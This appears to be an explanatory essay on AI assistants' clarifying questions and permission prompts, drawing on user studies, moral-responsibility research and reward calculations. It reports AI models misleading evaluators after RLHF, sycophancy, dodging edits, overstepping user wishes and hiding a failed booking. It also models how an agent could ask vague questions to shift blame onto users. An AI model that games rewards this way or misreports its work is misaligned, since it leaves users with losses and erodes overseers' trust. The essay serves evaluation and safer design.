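The last two columns differ significantly in the first three rows but not in the fourth. The first two columns are almost identical in those three rows. So nearly all the extra acceptance of flaws was in the parts the assistant had asked about. Someone who had just chosen to install the lock would be more likely to let the two-week bracket through than someone who had been asked only about the type of lock and the neighbour's access.

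Some people may have noticed the flaw and kept the paragraph anyway. The gap between the last two columns is 14 points for naming the flaw but only 6 for noticing it. Across both groups, people kept the flawed paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. But the researchers asked whether people had noticed the flaw only after explaining it, when it is easy to believe one had seen it all along.

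For the shop owner, the equivalent would be an export that applies the filter as she asked but leaves out every order after the first page. She is likely to confirm that the filter works and check nothing else.

### Feeling understood, or getting what one wanted

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people check less because they feel understood. Someone who answers a question and then sees the answer reflected in the recommendation may treat that part of the task as settled. The researchers call this "perceived task resolution". But the question was only about the preference for self-installation, and nobody had checked whether the delivery date met the deadline.

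Several results fit this explanation. People who answered questions rated the assistant higher for understanding their requirements and preferences (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7), and they felt they had less to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant was about the same, so they seem to have changed their view of the task more than their view of the assistant. However, 81% of them agreed that being asked questions had made them trust the final response more, which is hard to reconcile with the trust scores.

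Another explanation is that the answers also made the recommendations fit better. The paragraph always followed the participant's choice in the parts the assistant asked about, while the software picked one of the two options at random in the other parts. A paragraph that recommends the wrong option gives people a reason to read it closely and to write a request, where they may also mention the flaw. The better fit could therefore produce the same pattern even if nobody felt especially understood. Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations, and they suspect that both contribute.

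The distinction may not matter much to a company whose assistant already asks questions, since its recommendations will also follow the answers. It matters more for an assistant that infers preferences from old conversations without asking. If people check less because the recommendations fit better, they would check that assistant's recommendations less too. An experimenter could test this by surveying everyone's preferences a week earlier, then giving a third group recommendations that fit without asking any more questions.

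### From cat-sitting to real work

Nobody in the experiment had to live with the lock they chose. People might check more carefully when their own money is at stake, which could make the effect of questions smaller, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers also wrote all the recommendations in advance, at about 200 words each, and every participant sent the same prepared request. This made the two groups easy to compare, but it differs from working with an agent that produces several hundred lines of code. Checking that much code takes far more effort, so a programmer might be even more tempted to assume the work is right because they answered a question about it.

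Every flaw broke a written requirement that participants could see. In a pilot, people rarely caught factual errors, so the main experiment left them out. An error that contradicts the user's own answer, such as a paid installer for someone who chose to do the installation alone, would probably be easier to catch than either kind.

The paper is a preprint from November 2026. Most of the significant differences in acceptance have p-values of about 0.02 to 0.04, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and a replication by another team would make the result much more secure. The researchers also didn't ask participants whom they blamed for flaws they had let through.

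### Checking again where the user has stopped

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its plan rest on assumptions. They warn against marking a whole topic as "covered", because that could strengthen the impression that nobody needs to look at it again.

They also suggest that the assistant run extra checks on the parts of its work that use the person's answers, since people are most likely to miss errors there. This looks like the best of their ideas, though they didn't test any of them. In the lock scenario, the assistant can compare the deadline in the request with the delivery time in its own recommendation without taking any of the user's time.

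The assistant could also ask the user to compare the proposed schedule with the requirements before accepting it. That might catch the late bracket, but it makes the user do a check that the assistant could have done. Under the look-first rule, the assistant should ask the user to check only what it can't verify itself, such as whether the neighbour is comfortable using an app.

### Why satisfaction is a poor reward for questions

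Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the flaws. People who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation also don't yet know what they have missed.

Participants' usefulness ratings somewhat reflected errors, with flawed recommendations scoring 0.35 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale. But among people who had answered questions, flawed recommendations scored 0.28 points higher when the flaw was in the part the assistant had asked about than when it was in the other part. Ratings were therefore a weaker sign of errors in the part the assistant had asked about, which is also where people were most likely to accept them.

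Counting accepted recommendations would have a similar problem. The next table applies the experiment's acceptance rates to 100 recommendations to show how many more of them people would accept after answering questions.

| Share of recommendations with a flaw | Extra correct ones accepted | Extra flawed ones accepted | Total increase in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Two-thirds, as in the experiment | 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |

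If one recommendation in ten is flawed, the questions are probably worthwhile unless accepting a flawed recommendation does about ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. If two-thirds are flawed, the questions add more bad acceptances than good ones. A reward that counts acceptances would be about the same in both cases.

Developers train models on signals like these. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses heart reactions to estimate satisfaction, partly because they correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users return. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the way users respond to it. In their tests, this raised a measure of how often the model's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages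 by 3.13%. These are probably real improvements, but both numbers would also move this way if users checked the code less, at least until someone found the bugs. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered questions also kept more of what they were given and requested fewer changes.

The same doubt applies to studies that count satisfaction and saved time as benefits of asking. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask questions and make suggestions, then had 201 people write documents with it or with a comparison model. People who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and took 10.4% less time. Participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study can't show whether some of the saved time came from checking less, though the model may well have been more helpful. The training is less exposed to this problem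 because part of its reward compares the finished work with a reference answer.

Training models on human approval has previously increased approval without a matching gain in correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that such training raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3% but barely made them more correct, and people more often judged incorrect programs to be correct. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Early testers seemed to like the update, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days because it was too eager to please. Neither case involved clarifying questions, so we can only infer that training on satisfaction would teach an assistant to ask questions that lower scrutiny.

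The effect of ratings on clarifying questions also depends on which message users rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Rating each message separately would discourage asking, whereas rating the whole conversation could credit questions for the satisfaction they produce.

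Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model came from the edits it made. Because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but the original reward favoured a question whenever an edit looked likely to go badly, even if the request was clear.

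It is safer to base the reward on whether the finished work meets the requirements. If the hidden goal includes the one-week deadline, the agent loses reward for the two-week bracket whether or not the user spots it. A company could ask real users for their rating after the installation date has passed. Before a release, it could also run tests like this one, with planted flaws and volunteers who know that errors are possible. It could then compare how many flaws people catch when using a version of the assistant that asks more questions and one that asks fewer.

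## Who answers for an approved mistake? Questions that move blame to the user

A user who approves an agent's action can fairly be blamed for the result only if they could have foreseen what might go wrong and had a real chance to refuse. A bare request for permission can easily meet neither condition, and users of coding agents approve nearly all the requests they get. If training penalizes mistakes less when the user approved them, the agent also benefits from asking for approval without explaining the risk. None of the studies described here or in earlier sections shows a language model asking a question to deflect blame. The concern is based on how people behave and on calculations about incentives.

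### The operators at Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the position of people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed but jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More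 than a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the control room's designers had not given them the information they needed, and the plant's managers had tolerated weeks of trouble from the clogged pipe.

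The shop owner who approved the database migration was in a similar position on a much smaller scale. The agent wrote that the outage "resulted from the migration you approved". This got the order of events right but left out that only the agent had known about the lock on the orders table.

### When a yes makes someone responsible

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, list the conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The person must have helped to cause the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. The table applies these conditions to two versions of the agent's request.

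| Condition | "This requires a database migration. Proceed?" | The agent explains the lock and offers to run the migration overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Met, because her yes let the migration run | Met |
| A real choice | Doubtful, because the only alternative on offer was no export | Met |
| Knowledge | Not met, unless she knows databases well | Met |
| Lack of care | Not met | Possibly met, if she goes ahead at a busy time without a good reason |

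Whether the knowledge condition is met depends on the user. A database engineer would know that a migration can lock a table and could reasonably have asked about it, so the short question might be fair to the engineer but not to the shop owner.

Blame can also be shared. Porter and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. A careless user may likewise deserve some of the blame for an approved mistake, but that doesn't excuse anyone else who contributed to it.

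Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can't be morally or legally responsible for anything. On that view, the agent's summary takes blame off the company that built or deployed the agent, not off the agent itself.

### Two options are enough to make people feel responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

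The AI system was right on the first nine flights. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI system and its developer were.

People with only one action felt less responsible than people in the other three groups, who didn't differ significantly from one another. A standard calculation from the paper's test results suggests that the number of options explains about 36% of the variation in how responsible people felt. Those with one action also felt they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. However, they didn't hold the developer any more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have gone to nobody. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI system's rating, but its results section reports a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

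One group could only accept or reject a single action, as with "Proceed?", and rejected it about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues call this kind of refusal a pseudo-choice because doing nothing couldn't have resolved the situation.

People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so an agent could easily make users feel that a decision was theirs by offering just two options. If it asked the shop owner whether to run the migration now or at noon, she would probably feel that she had decided, even though both options lock the table while customers are shopping. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices, but they didn't test any, because their AI system removed only bad options. They also asked people how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them.

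### How handing over a decision shifts punishment

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an economics experiment that used punishment to measure blame. One of four players could divide money fairly or unfairly among the group, or let a second player decide. The unfair division benefited these two equally at the expense of the other two, who could then punish either of them. Passing on the decision shifted punishment away from the first player, which gave players a strong motive to do it.

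Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that the first player can shift blame even when the second player, the intermediary, can choose only between two unfair divisions. The losers punished the intermediary more than they did when the first player chose directly, and the first player was punished less and made more money. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only trigger a random draw. So people seem to blame someone for choosing even when all the options were bad, and an owner who has to pick between now and noon is in the same position.

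Trying to shift blame can also backfire. In a similar game in *Shifting blame* (Garofalo and Rott, 2018), either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced the division. When a spokesperson announced an unfair division and blame could be shifted, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the division was necessary, and people apparently took the regret as an attempt to avoid blame. An owner who reads "the migration you approved" might likewise trust the agent less.

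These were games about money between people. Unlike the intermediary, the shop owner also suffers the loss, and she is unlikely to punish herself for it. The shift in blame matters more when her business partner, her customers, or the procedure that scores the agent in training assigns it.

### How carefully people read permission requests

An approval is good evidence of a decision only if the person would have refused a bad request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

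A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are approving commands without reading them, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI has introduced a Codex mode in which a second agent reviews risky actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks, a rate that can't reasonably be attributed to boredom.

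Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

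These figures make it possible to estimate how much an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and users approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the action is dangerous is

0.10 × 0.864 / (0.10 × 0.864 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 9.0%

The user's yes has lowered the estimated risk by one percentage point.

Anthropic published the study to support replacing most permission prompts with its automated reviewer, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, though they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with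 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways.

People look more carefully at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about taste, but they suggest that people read a plan before answering. An agent that expects to delete a table could therefore say so in the plan, where the user is more likely to notice than in a prompt that follows dozens of others.

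Even a reviewer that detects the danger can read too much into a vague approval. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can permanently overwrite the project's history.

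### Confirmation as authority, or as a place to put the blame

There is a good case for asking people to confirm risky actions. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents with a built-in confirmation step for actions such as transferring money or deploying software. The step stops the agent so that the user can check that the action fits what they want and the risk they accept, and it records who approved what. Zhao and colleagues argue that responsibility for such decisions can't pass to a machine, so an identifiable person has to authorise them. Their design is conceptual, and they don't test whether users would check actions before approving them.

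Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, are more worried about the person asked to approve. They warn against adding people to a process "merely to absorb liability", and expect that people who get too many requests will start approving them by habit. They would let low-risk actions go ahead without interruption and make people think harder about uncertain or critical ones, for instance by requiring a justification. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly argue that oversight in general can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

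Both papers would reserve confirmation for actions that carry real risk, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither approach works if the question is uninformative. For tasks that pass through several agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent could meet this rule by asking only "OK to continue?", and the person would take on the liability without learning what it was for.

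Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to free up space in her database. The agent finds a 48,000-row table of old orders and no backup of it. It could ask, "Proceed with clean-up?" Or it could ask, "I'm about to delete the 2023 orders table, which has 48,000 rows. I found no backup, so I couldn't restore it. Should I delete it, back it up first (about ten minutes), or leave it alone?"

A log that records only "user approved" would look the same for both questions. But an owner who says yes to the short one may be thinking of temporary files, while an owner who says "delete it" to the longer one has decided what to do with her own records. The log should therefore include the full question along with the answer, which protects the agent's developer if the question was fair and the owner if it wasn't.

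The agent might not need to mention the missing backup, because it could make one in ten minutes. Asking a user to accept a risk that the agent could easily remove is much like asking for information it could have looked up.

### Why a vague question can pay

Suppose deleting the table has a 10% chance of destroying records the shop needs. If that happens, the agent loses 10 points of reward, or only 2 if the owner approved the deletion. Asking a question subtracts 0.1 points. The next table shows the agent's expected loss with the reduced penalty and with a penalty that stays at 10 even if she approved.

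| What the agent does | Penalty falls to 2 after approval | Penalty stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes without asking | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Asks a vague question, then deletes | 0.10 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Asks an informative question that halves the risk | 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

With the reduced penalty, asking the vague question lowers the agent's expected loss from 1.0 to 0.3, but the owner still faces a 10% risk and has spent time answering.

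The informative question is only 0.1 better for the agent than the vague one. If counting the rows and looking for a backup takes more effort than that gain is worth, or if the owner might say no and the agent would lose credit for an unfinished task, the vague question becomes better for the agent. With an equal penalty, the informative question is better by 0.5.

A reduced penalty has two other bad effects. First, the agent gains from a vague question whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1/8, or 1.25%, so it will ask for approval constantly, and users become less attentive as they see more prompts. Second, the agent gains less from taking precautions once it has approval. A backup that removes the whole risk lowers the agent's expected penalty by 1.0 if the owner hasn't approved the deletion, but by only 0.2 if she has. If backups take enough effort, the agent would do best to get her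 approval and then skip the backup.

If the penalty stays at 10, a question is worth asking only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 0.1/10, or one percentage point. An ordinary permission prompt barely meets this threshold. If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, the prompt lowers a 10% risk by about 1.4 points. Late in a session, when they refuse only 5%, it lowers the risk by 0.5 points and isn't worth asking. An equal penalty therefore encourages an agent to ask fewer questions and put more information in each.

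The penalty is there to shape the agent's behaviour and doesn't settle who deserves the blame, though it may seem harsh when a well-informed owner told the agent to act. It needn't make the agent refuse reasonable instructions if the reward counts what the owner gains. If freeing the space today is worth 3 points to her, going ahead still has an expected value of 3 − 1 = 2 points.

A developer could introduce the reduced penalty by accident. If a language model scores the agent's work from a log, it may treat the words "user approved" as consent and penalize the mistake less. Anthropic's reviewer made this kind of error with vague instructions, although it was checking actions in a finished product, not scoring attempts in training.

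### Checking what the approval was worth

An evaluator can compare the agent's question with its log to see whether the agent left out anything important it knew, such as having looked for a backup and found none. But counting only known facts would encourage the agent not to look, since an agent that never checks for a backup has nothing to disclose. The evaluator should also count any important fact that a quick search would have revealed. Repeated runs from the same point can identify these facts, just as they can identify questions the agent could have answered itself.

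Disclosure isn't enough if the user can't understand it. The evaluator can test this by showing the question to people with a similar background and asking what would happen if they said yes. If most of them don't realise that the old orders would be gone for good, the user's approval is weak evidence that they accepted that loss.

Planted commands can then show whether clearer wording leads to better decisions. Half the participants would see a vague request for a harmful action, and the other half a request that describes the harm. About 100 people per version would usually be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 14% to 30%. The planted request should come at different points in the session, because users refuse less often as prompts add up. The evaluator should also have some users say no, to see whether the agent offers an alternative or just asks again.

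An evaluator can also test whether the agent later uses the approval as an excuse. The evaluator simulates the same outage many times, with the user approving the agent's action in half the runs, and asks the agent for an incident report each time. The report can mention the approval, but it fails if it presents the approval as the cause or leaves out what the agent hadn't told the user. A fair report would read, "I ran the migration, which locked the orders table for an hour. You approved it, but I hadn't told you about the lock."

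Whoever scores these reports should be careful about trusting the agent's account of what the user agreed to. Anthropic shows its automated reviewer only what the user wrote and what the agent did. It hides the agent's messages partly so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with claims such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". A judge used in training would also need to see the agent's questions, but it could ignore everything the agent wrote about them afterwards.

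An agent might fail all these tests just because it writes poor questions. To test whether it asks to avoid blame, the evaluator has to change who gets the blame and keep everything else the same, including the actions, the risks and the user. In half the runs, the agent's instructions could say that approved actions won't count against it. If it asks vague questions more often in those runs, the protection from blame is the likely reason. The nearest existing result is the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model asked for more information to avoid admitting that a booking had failed. The model was avoiding bad feedback, though, and didn't try to blame the user.
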